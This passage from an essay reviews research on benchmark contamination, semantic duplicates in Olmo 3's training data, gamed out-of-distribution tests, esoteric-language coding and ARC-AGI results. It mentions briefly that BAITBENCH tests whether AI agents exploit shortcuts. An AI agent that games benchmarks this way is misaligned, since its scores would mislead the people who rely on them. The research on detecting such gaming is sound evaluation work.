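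The strong form is therefore a claim about particular models and benchmarks, and researchers can check it by looking at how models perform on test items with no match in the training data. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI found 25 per cent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 solved 67 per cent of the set. Even if it solved every leaked problem, it still solved 56 per cent of the others (42 of every 75). This would refute the strong form for HumanEval if the 25 per cent included every near match. But OpenAI counted only overlaps of at least 50 characters, so it could easily have missed paraphrases.

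### How matches arise

Randomly splitting a dataset can put near-copies in both the training and test sets, for example when one patient has a scan in each. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents exploit shortcuts, cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that lists this among the most common kinds of leakage in the research fields it covers.

Even without near-copies, a random split gives the training and test sets the same quirks. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of VQA v2, a dataset of questions about photographs. The right answer to most of its "Is there a … in the image?" questions is yes. A program that ignores the photographs can learn this from the training set and use it to answer test questions correctly. This works even if no test item has a match in the training data, so the example supports only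 the weak form of the claim.

Other matches come from leaks. Benchmarks are usually public, so a model trained on web text can pick up the questions along with the answers. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis in which the developers of Meta's language model Llama 2 found that over 10 per cent of the test questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, were highly contaminated.

Paraphrases are harder to spot. Yang and colleagues reworded a problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs. Their version has the same story and numbers, but shares no run of more than four words with the original. They reworded whole benchmarks in this way and trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on them. Its score rose from 28.7 to 95.3 per cent on the original GSM8K and from 54.8 to 85.9 per cent on MMLU. Training on a Chinese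 translation of MMLU still brought it to 80.9 per cent on the English original. Paraphrases can therefore raise scores a great deal. No developer would train on a reworded copy of an entire benchmark by accident, but smaller overlaps do occur that way. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 12.8 per cent of HumanEval in a training set that GPT-3.5 had written.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, go further. They call a training item a *semantic duplicate* of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second, however different the wording. One of their test items asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a string of 0s and 1s. The matching training item asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. If every 0 counts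 as +1 and every 1 as −1, the first problem becomes the second. Noticing this takes some insight, so this kind of match is far from the strong form's near-literal match.

Training on the test task can also mean practising a benchmark's format without using any of its items, for instance on thousands of other multiple-choice questions.

### What the usual filters miss

Developers try to remove test items from the training data, a process called decontamination. The best-known method comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. The researchers searched the training data for runs of 13 words that also appeared in a benchmark, then deleted each run and a 200-character window around it. Because of a bug, the filter failed on long documents such as books, and they had to leave several benchmarks out of the paper.

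A filter of this kind is fast but crude. It misses the reworded duck problem, which shares at most four consecutive words with the original. It can also raise false alarms. Yang and colleagues show two different MMLU questions about group theory that trigger a match because they offer the same four answers, "True, True", "False, False" and so on. Requiring a shorter run of matching words makes false alarms more common. *Latxa* (2024), which presents a language model for Basque, points out that runs of one to five words are often common phrases.

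Researchers have also used these filters to estimate how much overlap raises scores. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) compared a model's score on whole benchmarks with its score on the items that did not overlap with the training data. After setting some datasets aside, it found only two on which the model scored more than 1 per cent worse on the clean items. This is evidence against the strong form, although the clean items may have been easier or harder than the rest, and some may have had paraphrases in the training data.

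Oren and colleagues developed a test for benchmark contamination that doesn't require access to the training data. A model that has memorised a benchmark file should assign a higher probability to the items in their published order than in a shuffled order. They tested five models on eight benchmarks and found no evidence of pervasive verbatim contamination, and only mild signs of any contamination for MMLU. Their method can't detect paraphrases, or items that appeared separately and in a different order in the training data.

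A filter has to compare meanings to find paraphrases. One method uses an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a network computes for each text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The developer then has to choose how similar two texts may be. A strict limit discards many harmless texts on the same subject, while a loose one lets paraphrases through. Yang and colleagues therefore use embeddings only to find the closest candidates and have a language model decide which are the same problem.

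Some developers now check for overlap between training and test data in a similar way. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) combines searches for exact runs of matching text and near-duplicates with an assessment of similarity in meaning. It compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, about five million pairs. Comparing every pair is manageable for a small collection of tasks, but pretraining data contain billions of texts.

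### The search of Olmo 3's training data

Few developers publish their training data, so Spiesberger and colleagues studied Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They embedded all the data from the later stages of its training and a 1 per cent sample of the pretraining data. For each test item, they took the 100 closest texts in each of five datasets and had a language model judge whether any was a semantic duplicate. A stronger model then rechecked the pairs the first had flagged.

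Researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 75.9 per cent of the problems from CodeForces, a website for programming contests. The MBPP result isn't very surprising, because any large collection of code will contain solutions to exercises such as computing the volume of a sphere or picking the even numbers from a list. The CodeForces result is more interesting because those problems are much harder.

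Spiesberger and colleagues sorted the 1,150 CodeForces pairs by type. In 63.2 per cent, the two problems had different statements and shared only the algorithm. Another 15.3 per cent were close to verbatim, and 9.9 per cent were paraphrases in the same language. Most of the matches are therefore like the example of the 0s and 1s, where the solver still has to see that a known method applies, so the 75.9 per cent doesn't mean that three quarters of the contest problems had leaked.

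The judge's mistakes also matter, because a problem counts as duplicated if even one of its candidates is. When the researchers checked the first judge against their own labels, it wrongly accepted about 4.5 per cent of unrelated MBPP pairs. If such errors were independent, 100 unrelated candidates would produce at least one false match 99 per cent of the time. The second check was meant to remove these. The MBPP result would hold without it, since the closest match was a duplicate for about 90 per cent of the problems. For CodeForces this share was only 28.4 per cent, so its total depends much more on lower-ranked matches. Against the researchers' labels, however, the judge accepted no unrelated CodeForces pairs and missed 30.4 per cent of those in which the training problem was a harder version of the test problem. Spiesberger and colleagues regard their totals as lower bounds, partly because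 they searched so little of the pretraining data.

They then ran several developers' published filters on the duplicates. No filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of them. The 13-word rule caught 6.1 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1 per cent of the MBPP ones, and all the filters together caught 10.9 and 0.6 per cent respectively. These rates may be low partly because the Olmo team had already filtered the data, which may have removed the easiest matches. But if most duplicates share only an algorithm with the test item, a filter that compares strings of words would miss them anyway.

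The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the data for Olmo 3's last training stage. The Olmo team had reported scores on these puzzles and has since fixed the problem. The model's score on them rose from 28.4 to 32.9 per cent during that stage. It had risen more, from 18 to 28.4 per cent, in the stage before, where Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates.

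### Training on half a benchmark

Finding duplicates doesn't show that they raise scores, so Spiesberger and colleagues tested this by splitting each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of the first half, which they call "seen". They then tested it on the original items of both halves and on a control benchmark from a similar field. A model that only recalled answers would improve on the seen half alone. If it also improves on the held-out half but not on the control, they call the result *shallow generalisation*.

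The third benchmark, MuSR, consists of murder mysteries with two suspects. Each story was generated from a logical outline, so Spiesberger and colleagues could make semantic duplicates by writing new stories from the same or slightly altered outlines. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, or the range of percentages where they tried several kinds of semantic duplicate.

| Benchmark and control | Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Held-out half | Control |
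|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, with TrueDetective | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, with ARC-Challenge | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
| MBPP, with HumanEval | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
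| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

The MuSR results fit shallow generalisation best. Training on either exact or semantic duplicates raised the model's score by about 20 points on both halves but didn't improve it on TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles. Training on texts that were close to MuSR items in embedding space but weren't duplicates made little difference. The model had probably learned how these particular mysteries work. Their outlines specify each suspect's means, motive and opportunity, so a solver that learns to check for these will do better on every MuSR story but not necessarily on other detective puzzles.

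Part of the gain probably came from the worked solutions. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, wrote the reasoning that Olmo 3 learned to imitate. When a weaker model wrote the reasoning, Olmo 3 reached about 82 per cent instead of 86.

The other benchmarks fit less well. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one kind lowered the score by more than eight points. Because of the leak, many of the "held-out" puzzles were also already in Olmo 3's training data. Semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised the score on both halves of MBPP, and also raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points. This counts against the claim that the gains are shallow, because HumanEval is the best of the three controls, being both similar to its benchmark and within the model's reach. Olmo 3 scores 28 per cent on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24, so that test may be too hard to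 show an improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that flat scores on such controls are only weak evidence against transfer.

### Duplicates at a realistic rate

In these experiments every training example was a duplicate, which never happens in practice. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore estimated how often duplicates occur naturally. Among the 0.1 per cent of training texts closest to an MBPP problem, about 40 per cent were semantic duplicates of it, or 4 in every 10,000 texts. They then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with semantic duplicates of MuSR stories, four for each of the 125 stories in the seen half. For comparison, they trained the same models on 10,000 ordinary examples.

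After ten passes through the data, the models trained on semantic duplicates did 10 to 11 points better on the held-out stories than those trained without duplicates. Olmo 3 scored 62.4 per cent with duplicates and 51.0 without, Qwen3-8B 68.9 and 59.0, and Qwen3.5-9B 74.7 and 63.3. Exact duplicates helped the Qwen models about as much but gave Olmo 3 practically no gain.

Calling the rate "realistic" needs some qualification, because it comes from MBPP, whose simple exercises are widespread, whereas the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Over ten passes, each seen story also appeared 40 times in some version. The models started at 50 to 55 per cent on a test with two possible answers, barely better than chance, so they had a lot to gain from learning what kind of question they faced. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model without duplicates fell from 57.4 per cent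 after five passes to 51.0 after ten.

All the models in these experiments had between seven and nine billion parameters. Leading models are far larger and train on much more data, which probably contains more duplicates. But a larger model might also need duplicates less, and nobody outside the companies that train these models can inspect the data to find out.

### What this does to the strong form

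The gains on held-out stories are hard to reconcile with the strong form of the claim. Those stories had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data, so the models couldn't have improved on them by recalling answers. Olmo 3 also scored 66 per cent on MuSR before this fine-tuning, although the search had found nothing like MuSR in its data. That is only 16 points above chance, but more than one would expect if scores depended on near-literal matches.

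The results don't show a general skill either. If practising murder mysteries had taught Olmo 3 to reason better about evidence, it should have improved on other puzzles too, but apart from HumanEval there is little sign of that. The models seem to have learned something that helps with one benchmark's items and little else. This fits the weak form quite well, since the held-out stories come from the same source as the ones the models had seen.

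Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that part of the progress of language models on reasoning benchmarks reflects a growing number of semantic duplicates in their training data. Their experiments make this plausible but don't measure it, because they only tested whether adding duplicates would raise scores. Measuring the effect on existing scores would require removing the natural duplicates and retraining the model. They say that the gains are "confounded (and so partially shallow)", not that they are "illusory".

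They also consider the objection that broad enough training makes a model useful even if its generalisation is mostly shallow. They accept this, but say developers should then be open that a benchmark doesn't test a model on anything new. This seems right, because a score that reflects how useful a model is for familiar work can still be a poor guide to what it will do with unfamiliar work.

### Language models as approximate retrieval

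In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati makes a related argument about language models in general, describing them as "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts the next word from the few words before it, using counts of word sequences in its training text. Kambhampati argues that large language models do this on a much greater scale, which makes them good at "universal approximate retrieval". The retrieval is approximate because a model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, mixing its sources, instead of returning exactly what was stored, as a database does. In his view, this explains both their creativity and their tendency to make things up.

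GPT-4 did better than earlier models at planning problems, which could mean that it had learned to plan or just that it had more text to retrieve from. One way to test this is to give the objects and actions in a problem misleading names, which makes retrieval harder without changing the logic.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), by Kambhampati and colleagues, recommends using language models to generate ideas and candidate plans, then checking these with a separate, reliable program.

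The trouble with this view is the word "approximate". Like "recombination" in the board-game example, it can stretch to cover any answer, which would make the claim impossible to refute. A more precise version is that the model's answer is an average of the answers to similar training items:

answer(x) = Σ w(x, xᵢ) × yᵢ / Σ w(x, xᵢ), summed over all training items (xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here w(x, xᵢ) is the similarity between the new question and a stored one. An estate agent who values a house by averaging the prices of similar houses follows this rule. For text, the rule would average the probabilities of the next word.

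Whether this view holds depends on how one measures similarity. If similarity means shared words or a shared subject, the MuSR experiment counts against the view, because training on the nearest texts that weren't duplicates barely helped, though the model's own measure of similarity may differ from the one the researchers used. The view is more plausible, but much weaker, if similarity means having the same solution. To retrieve the problem about sums when faced with the one about 0s and 1s, a system has to recognise that one can be turned into the other, which is most of what solving the problem requires and much of what people mean by reasoning.

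Another reply is that a model writing out its reasoning can combine many retrieved steps into a solution nobody has written down before, much as people use the times table to multiply long numbers.

Kambhampati's own group revised its position in this direction. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) tested o1, an early OpenAI model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The paper calls o1 "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs" and describes the change as a move from approximate retrieval to approximate reasoning. On planning problems with disguised names, an early version of o1 wrote more when the shortest solution was longer. One would expect this from a system that works through a problem, since looking up a long plan needn't take more thought than looking up a short one. The group still judged o1 to be far from robust, but that judgment was about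 2024 models.

### Out-of-distribution benchmarks can be gamed too

An obvious response to the weak form is to test models on data from a different distribution. Teney and colleagues examined a benchmark built to do this and found that researchers had learned to score well on it without making their models much better.

The VQA-CP benchmark uses the questions and photographs of VQA v2, but its creators sorted them so that the usual answers differ between training and testing. If the answer to most questions with a certain opening is yes in the training set, it is no for most of them in the test set. A model that has learned to say yes without looking at the photograph will do badly. But a researcher who knows how the benchmark works can build a model that is biased towards answers that were rare in training.

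To show how well this trick works, Teney and colleagues wrote a program that ignores the photograph. It reads the first few words of the question and guesses at random, favouring the answers that were rare after those words in the training set. It got 83 per cent of the yes-or-no questions and 49 per cent of the number questions right, compared with 73 and 31 per cent for the best published methods they compared it with. On all other questions, which have many possible answers, it scored almost zero.

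When an ordinary trained model was prevented from giving the answer it ranked most likely, its accuracy rose from 43 to 82 per cent on yes-or-no questions in the test set, but fell from 79 to 44 per cent on questions that resembled the training set.

Researchers could make this mistake without intending to. VQA-CP has no validation set (a separate set for adjusting a model before the final test), so most of them adjusted their methods on the test set and kept whatever worked. To check that a method still did well on ordinary questions, they usually retrained it on VQA v2. Yes and no are about equally common answers there, so a method that worked by reversing the usual answers had little to reverse and looked harmless.

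VQA-CP meets the formal definition of an out-of-distribution test, but system developers knew how the training and test distributions differed and could prepare for the change. In Chollet's terms, the test data were new to the system but not to its developers. A good score shows that a method can handle one known change, but it is little evidence that the method can handle changes its developers don't know about in advance.

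### Better tests

Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same model on both familiar and shifted data, so that a gain on one can't hide a loss on the other. They also want future benchmarks to include several kinds and sizes of shift, because a trick that exploits one is unlikely to work for all.

Keeping the test items private prevents direct leaks, but if the private questions resemble public ones, the training data may still contain semantic duplicates, which are the same problems in other words. The protection also weakens as developers use the scores to choose between versions of a model.

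Another remedy is to use items written after the model's training data were collected. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, chose two datasets from 2022, one of product reviews and one of medical cases, because ChatGPT's training data reportedly ended in 2021. They say they couldn't verify that the datasets were out-of-distribution, and suggest calling them "out-of-example" instead. The distinction is sensible, because a review written in 2022 is unseen but may be much like the millions written before it.

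Yang and colleagues propose single-use exams, modelled on programming contests. A new contest rules out verbatim leaks, but its problems may well use the same algorithms as earlier texts. When Spiesberger and colleagues looked for matches to problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, most of the texts they found shared only an algorithm with the problem.

The most demanding option is a single-use test from a different source. For example, to find out whether a system can explain what a program does, one could train it on Python programs and test it on Java programs. Success would be better evidence of the general skill than success on more Python. The test has to be single-use because developers who adjust the system after seeing its Java score have started to prepare it for Java. If a language model has already been trained on a lot of both languages, the examiner would need to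 find a source that is new to it, which is difficult without access to the training data.

A larger difference between training and test isn't always better, however. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents learn from experience with business tasks, gives each agent five practice tasks and five related test tasks. If the practice tasks demonstrate the exact procedure the test requires, an improvement may only mean that the agent has copied a template. If they are unrelated to the test, a lack of improvement doesn't show that the agent can't learn, because there was nothing useful to learn. The designers therefore spread individual rules across the practice tasks and recombine them in the test, and they record which parts of the test depend on which rules. They can do this because they wrote both sets of tasks, but they have no such record of what a language model learned before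 it reached the benchmark.

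## What happens when tests depart from the training conditions

### Rebuilt test sets

A test departs least from the training conditions when its makers try to copy an existing one, as Recht and colleagues did with ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Models were less accurate on both new tests, with a drop of 3 to 15 percentage points on the copy of CIFAR-10, but their ranking barely changed.

The new ImageNet photographs were probably just a little harder. Recht and colleagues had asked online workers whether each photograph showed the object in question. When the researchers kept only the photographs that nearly all the workers recognised, the drop in scores disappeared. A small, unintended difference in how people select test items can thus move a score by more than ten points.

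In 2021, Miller and colleagues looked at larger changes and found that accuracy on shifted images usually rises almost in step with accuracy on the original test. The relationship was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for tissue slides from a new hospital. It can even reverse. When Zech and colleagues took nearly all the pneumonia cases in their training pool from one hospital, the network did better on the pool but worse in Indiana. In-distribution accuracy is a good guide to accuracy elsewhere when the same features help in both places, but not when a model has gained its accuracy through a *shortcut*, a rule based on a feature that predicts well on the training distribution but is unreliable elsewhere.

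### Altered problems

Researchers can test language models on new problems of an old type, or change something about a problem that shouldn't affect the answer. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites an example of each. Zhang and colleagues compared models' results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GSM1k, a similar set free of contamination. Some models did up to 8 per cent worse on GSM1k. Gupta and colleagues changed only the order of the answer choices in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, which lowered accuracy by up to 13 per cent.

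The models may have scored lower on GSM1k because they had memorised some of the old problems, or because the new problems are slightly harder, as with ImageNet. Harder questions can't explain the MMLU result because the questions were the same. Some models must have been using the position of the answers, either because they had memorised the original layout or because they favoured certain positions. But even the largest drop in each comparison left most of the score intact. If the models had needed near-literal matches to solve school mathematics, they should have lost far more on GSM1k.

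### Other datasets for the same task

A bigger step is to keep the task the same but take the test items from a different dataset. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that passes one test of this kind will pass another. They used natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. "A man is playing a guitar on stage" implies "A man is performing", but not "A man is famous". They fine-tuned seven models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on 128 examples from either the SNLI or the MNLI dataset, then tested each model on new items from that dataset and from seven others.

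The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the largest model in each family after training on SNLI. Guessing would get 50% right. PAWS contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words but often differ in meaning.

| Model | SNLI (in-domain) | MNLI | SciTail | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion parameters | 96.1 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 49.7 |
| OLMo2, 32 billion parameters | 98.0 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 69.6 |

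A researcher who tested only on SciTail would conclude that the OPT model generalises better, and one who tested only on PAWS would conclude the opposite.

Two test scores can rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task as a whole. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues measured each model at several points during fine-tuning. For each dataset d, they fitted a curve f that predicts the score on d from the in-domain score at the same point, and kept the part that the curve didn't predict:

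e(d) = score on d − f(in-domain score)

If a model's in-domain score predicts 70 per cent on a dataset and the model gets 75, then the difference, e, is 5 percentage points. The *partial correlation* of two datasets is the correlation between their values of e over the course of training. A positive partial correlation means that when a model does better than predicted on one dataset, it tends to do so on the other.

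Partial correlations were strongly positive for some pairs of datasets and negative for others, and the sign for a given pair could change from one model to another. Using larger models or a different training set did not make the pattern clearer. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that claims about generalisation should be based on several out-of-distribution test sets. This seems right, though they studied only one task, and some of the inconsistency may be noise. For the largest OLMo2 model trained on MNLI, accuracy on SNLI varied by about 25 points either way across three runs.

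A model can also score well on an out-of-distribution test by using the shortcut the test was meant to expose. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, studied models that answer a question by picking out a phrase from a passage. One known shortcut is to pick a phrase near words that also occur in the question. To measure how much a model depends on a shortcut, they split the in-distribution test items into those the shortcut solves and those it doesn't, and calculated how much accuracy dropped from the first group to the second.

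They then ranked the models by this measure and compared that ranking with the ranking by score on each of five out-of-distribution datasets, using a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The match was above 0.8 for TriviaQA and 0.70 for the ordinary in-distribution test, but only 0.09 for NaturalQuestions, another out-of-distribution dataset. Someone who picked the "most robust" model by its NaturalQuestions score could choose one that depended 23 per cent more on shortcuts.

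Štefánik and colleagues partly attribute this to shortcuts that datasets share. A model they trained on TriviaQA relied on the original dataset's shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on that dataset. Datasets from different sources can have the same flaw, for instance because their writers worked in similar ways. The study covers only shortcuts that were already known, so the models may also rely on others.

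### Controlled training data

Because companies keep their commercial training data secret, Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch for *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, using only operations on short strings of letters with the intermediate steps written out. The models were always correct when a test used a sequence of operations from the training data, but almost never correct when the sequence was new. A little fine-tuning on examples of the new sequence fixed the failure.

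This result shows that a system can perform perfectly on its training distribution and fail completely just outside it, even when it writes out its reasoning. It is much weaker evidence about commercial models. Training a small model on only a few operations does little to teach it that operations are separable parts, whereas a model trained on most of the public internet has been exposed to millions of procedures in different combinations.

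### Programming in rare languages

Sharma and Chopra tested leading models on five *esoteric languages*, programming languages that hobbyists designed to be strange and that are rare in training text. They wrote 80 short problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence that can be picked out of a list, and asked the models to solve them in these languages. Brainfuck has eight commands, which mostly move a pointer along a row of memory cells and change the number in each. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks mean anything. A Befunge-98 program is a grid that the computer reads in several directions, a Shakespeare program looks like a play, and Unlambda builds everything out of a few abstract functions.

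Languages such as Brainfuck and Shakespeare can express any algorithm that Python can, so the algorithmic problem stayed the same when the test changed the language. GitHub, the main public store of program code, has 684,596 projects labelled Python, 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 11 labelled Shakespeare. Developers also have little commercial reason to train their models on these languages.

In Python and JavaScript, the best models solved all 80 problems. The best result in any esoteric language was 11.2 per cent, in Befunge-98, although the prompts included the language's documentation. In these languages, no model solved a problem above the easiest of four difficulty levels. Adding three worked examples raised the average by 0.8 points, and giving the models eight attempts at each problem hardly helped. The kind of mistake depended on the language. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare,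 70 to 100 per cent of the programs that GPT-5.4 wrote without examples were invalid. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of its programs were valid but many did the wrong thing.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap to leaving the training distribution, but they acknowledge that the languages are also hard by design. A good programmer who solves a problem in Python in five minutes may need a day to solve it in Brainfuck, even with the manual. So the experiment changed both the model's familiarity with the language and the difficulty of writing in it.

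A follow-up within months produced very different results. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six models the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because it ran too slowly. This time the models worked as agents that could edit files, run programs without limit, keep their files from one problem to the next and submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7 per cent of the problems on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9 per cent.

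The strongest agents often didn't write Brainfuck at all. They wrote a Python program that produced the Brainfuck program, and then tested and repaired the Python. Sharma and colleagues call this *metaprogramming*. Nobody had suggested it to the agents. When the researchers banned it, the scores fell sharply. The results of both studies for GPT-5.4 in Brainfuck can be put side by side:

| What GPT-5.4 could do | Problems solved, out of 80 |
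|---|---|
| Answer once, from the documentation | 2 |
| Revise its program up to five times after seeing the errors | 5 |
| Work as an agent, but write the Brainfuck itself | 29 |
| Work as an agent and generate the Brainfuck from Python | 79 |

The model was the same in every row. It never learned to program in Brainfuck, but turned the unfamiliar task into a familiar one. People cope with much that is unfamiliar in the same way. This isn't automatic, because the Python program has to encode the rules of Brainfuck correctly and the agent has to work out where its own attempts go wrong.

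Weaker agents couldn't generate Brainfuck code from another language even when told to. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems on its own and still 12 with written advice to use this method. It solved 64 when given a small library of ready-made Python tools, taken mostly from Opus 4.6's work and containing no solutions. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 4 to only 7 with the same library. Sonnet evidently lacked the tools rather than the idea. Its improvement also shows how much a score can depend on software the tested model didn't write.

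These results suggest that familiar tests are a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar work. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real Python software, the six agents all scored between 73 and 80 per cent. Kimi K2.5 was less than 3 points behind Opus 4.6 there, but 76 points behind it in the rare languages. Sharma and colleagues tested each model inside its own coding software, which may explain part of this spread, but the results were similar when they ran the two strongest models in a common program.

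### The ARC puzzles

Chollet designed each ARC puzzle to be unfamiliar. A puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 cells. A hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by filling in each enclosed area. The test-taker has to apply the rule to another grid. Every puzzle has its own rule. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call *core knowledge*, such as the idea of an object and basic geometry.

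The ARC puzzles remained difficult for AI systems for several years. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5 per cent with networks that continued training during the test. A harder second version followed in 2025. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on the first version and 90.4 per cent on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

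The foundation doesn't credit all of this progress to adaptation. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles and solve them, check the solutions by program, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, training covers the space of possible puzzles so densely that the model has little need to adapt. The private test puzzles are still unseen, but they come from a distribution that training has covered. The foundation believes this has happened, whether by design or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a puzzle as bare numbers, referred in its reasoning to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither them nor ARC. This is good evidence that the training material included ARC data, but it doesn't show how much the data raised the score.

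### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy, and in later levels the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

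There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the public games, or about seven per game. The private games are harder and, by design, use different mechanics from the public ones, so training on the public games gives developers little direct help.

The foundation also required the games to differ from each other. As a practical test, it treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions joined together. This test is lenient, because two games could have a good deal in common and still pass. If their separate solutions are equally long, the games fail only when a shared program is no longer than one of those solutions.

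The score rewards efficiency as well as success. For each level that a system completes,

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the number of moves in the human baseline and a is the number the system used. A system that needs ten times as many moves as the baseline gets 1 per cent. A system that beats the baseline gets a small bonus, but no game can count for more than 100 per cent. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on, and levels that the system doesn't complete count as zero. The final score is the average over all games.

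Suppose a game has five levels, so that the weights add up to 15. A system that completes the first three in twice as many moves as the baseline scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15, or 10 per cent. If it completes all five at that pace, it scores 25 per cent. A system can therefore succeed at much of a game and still score low. That does not explain the low scores at launch, however. The foundation stops a system once it has used about five times as many moves as a typical person, and a system would average 0.5 per cent if it finished the first level of one game in thirteen at human speed and nothing else.

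Only moves count. A system may think for as long as it likes between them, at any expense.

### What the human scores show

The foundation states that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game without instructions, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. Games that failed this test went back to their developers. The 100 per cent figure therefore results from how the games were selected. It doesn't mean that any one person solved all the games, or that most people who tried a given game finished it, although for many games six or more of the ten did.

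The human baseline in ARC-AGI-3 is the upper-median number of moves among the people who completed a level, so those who gave up don't affect it. At launch it was the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. If four of ten people finish a five-level game at baseline speed and the other six match the baseline for three levels and then get stuck, the average human score is 64 per cent. The foundation's testing doesn't establish Alberto's claim, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, that humans reliably score over 90 per cent.

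The testing shows that people can learn the games from the screen alone. Successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes, so a system that fails isn't missing some fact that the game withholds. But although the individual games were new to the players, the general idea surely wasn't, since most adults have played some game in which keys move a shape around and each level is harder than the last.

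### Six months of results

When the benchmark came out, the best commercial model, Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent on the semi-private games, according to the foundation's revised figures. Alberto gives 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5, 1.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, Greg Kamradt reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and prompts during a test.

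Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, so little remains of the gap that the benchmark was built to measure. But the 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game, while the foundation paid human players about $13 to $21 per game in fees and bonuses. A measure of efficiency that counted computing as well as moves would still favour people by a wide margin.

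The foundation's public competition, ARC Prize 2026, runs under much tighter limits. Entries have no network access, so they can't call a commercial model. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that one system scored 16.53 on the competition's hidden games, running on a single graphics processor for at most nine hours. This is one entry's score, not the final result. The paper argues that such systems are limited by how they perceive the grid, not by how they plan moves. The foundation concluded that perception was not the limit for leading commercial models, but those models are far larger, so both conclusions could be right.

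### What the harness contributes

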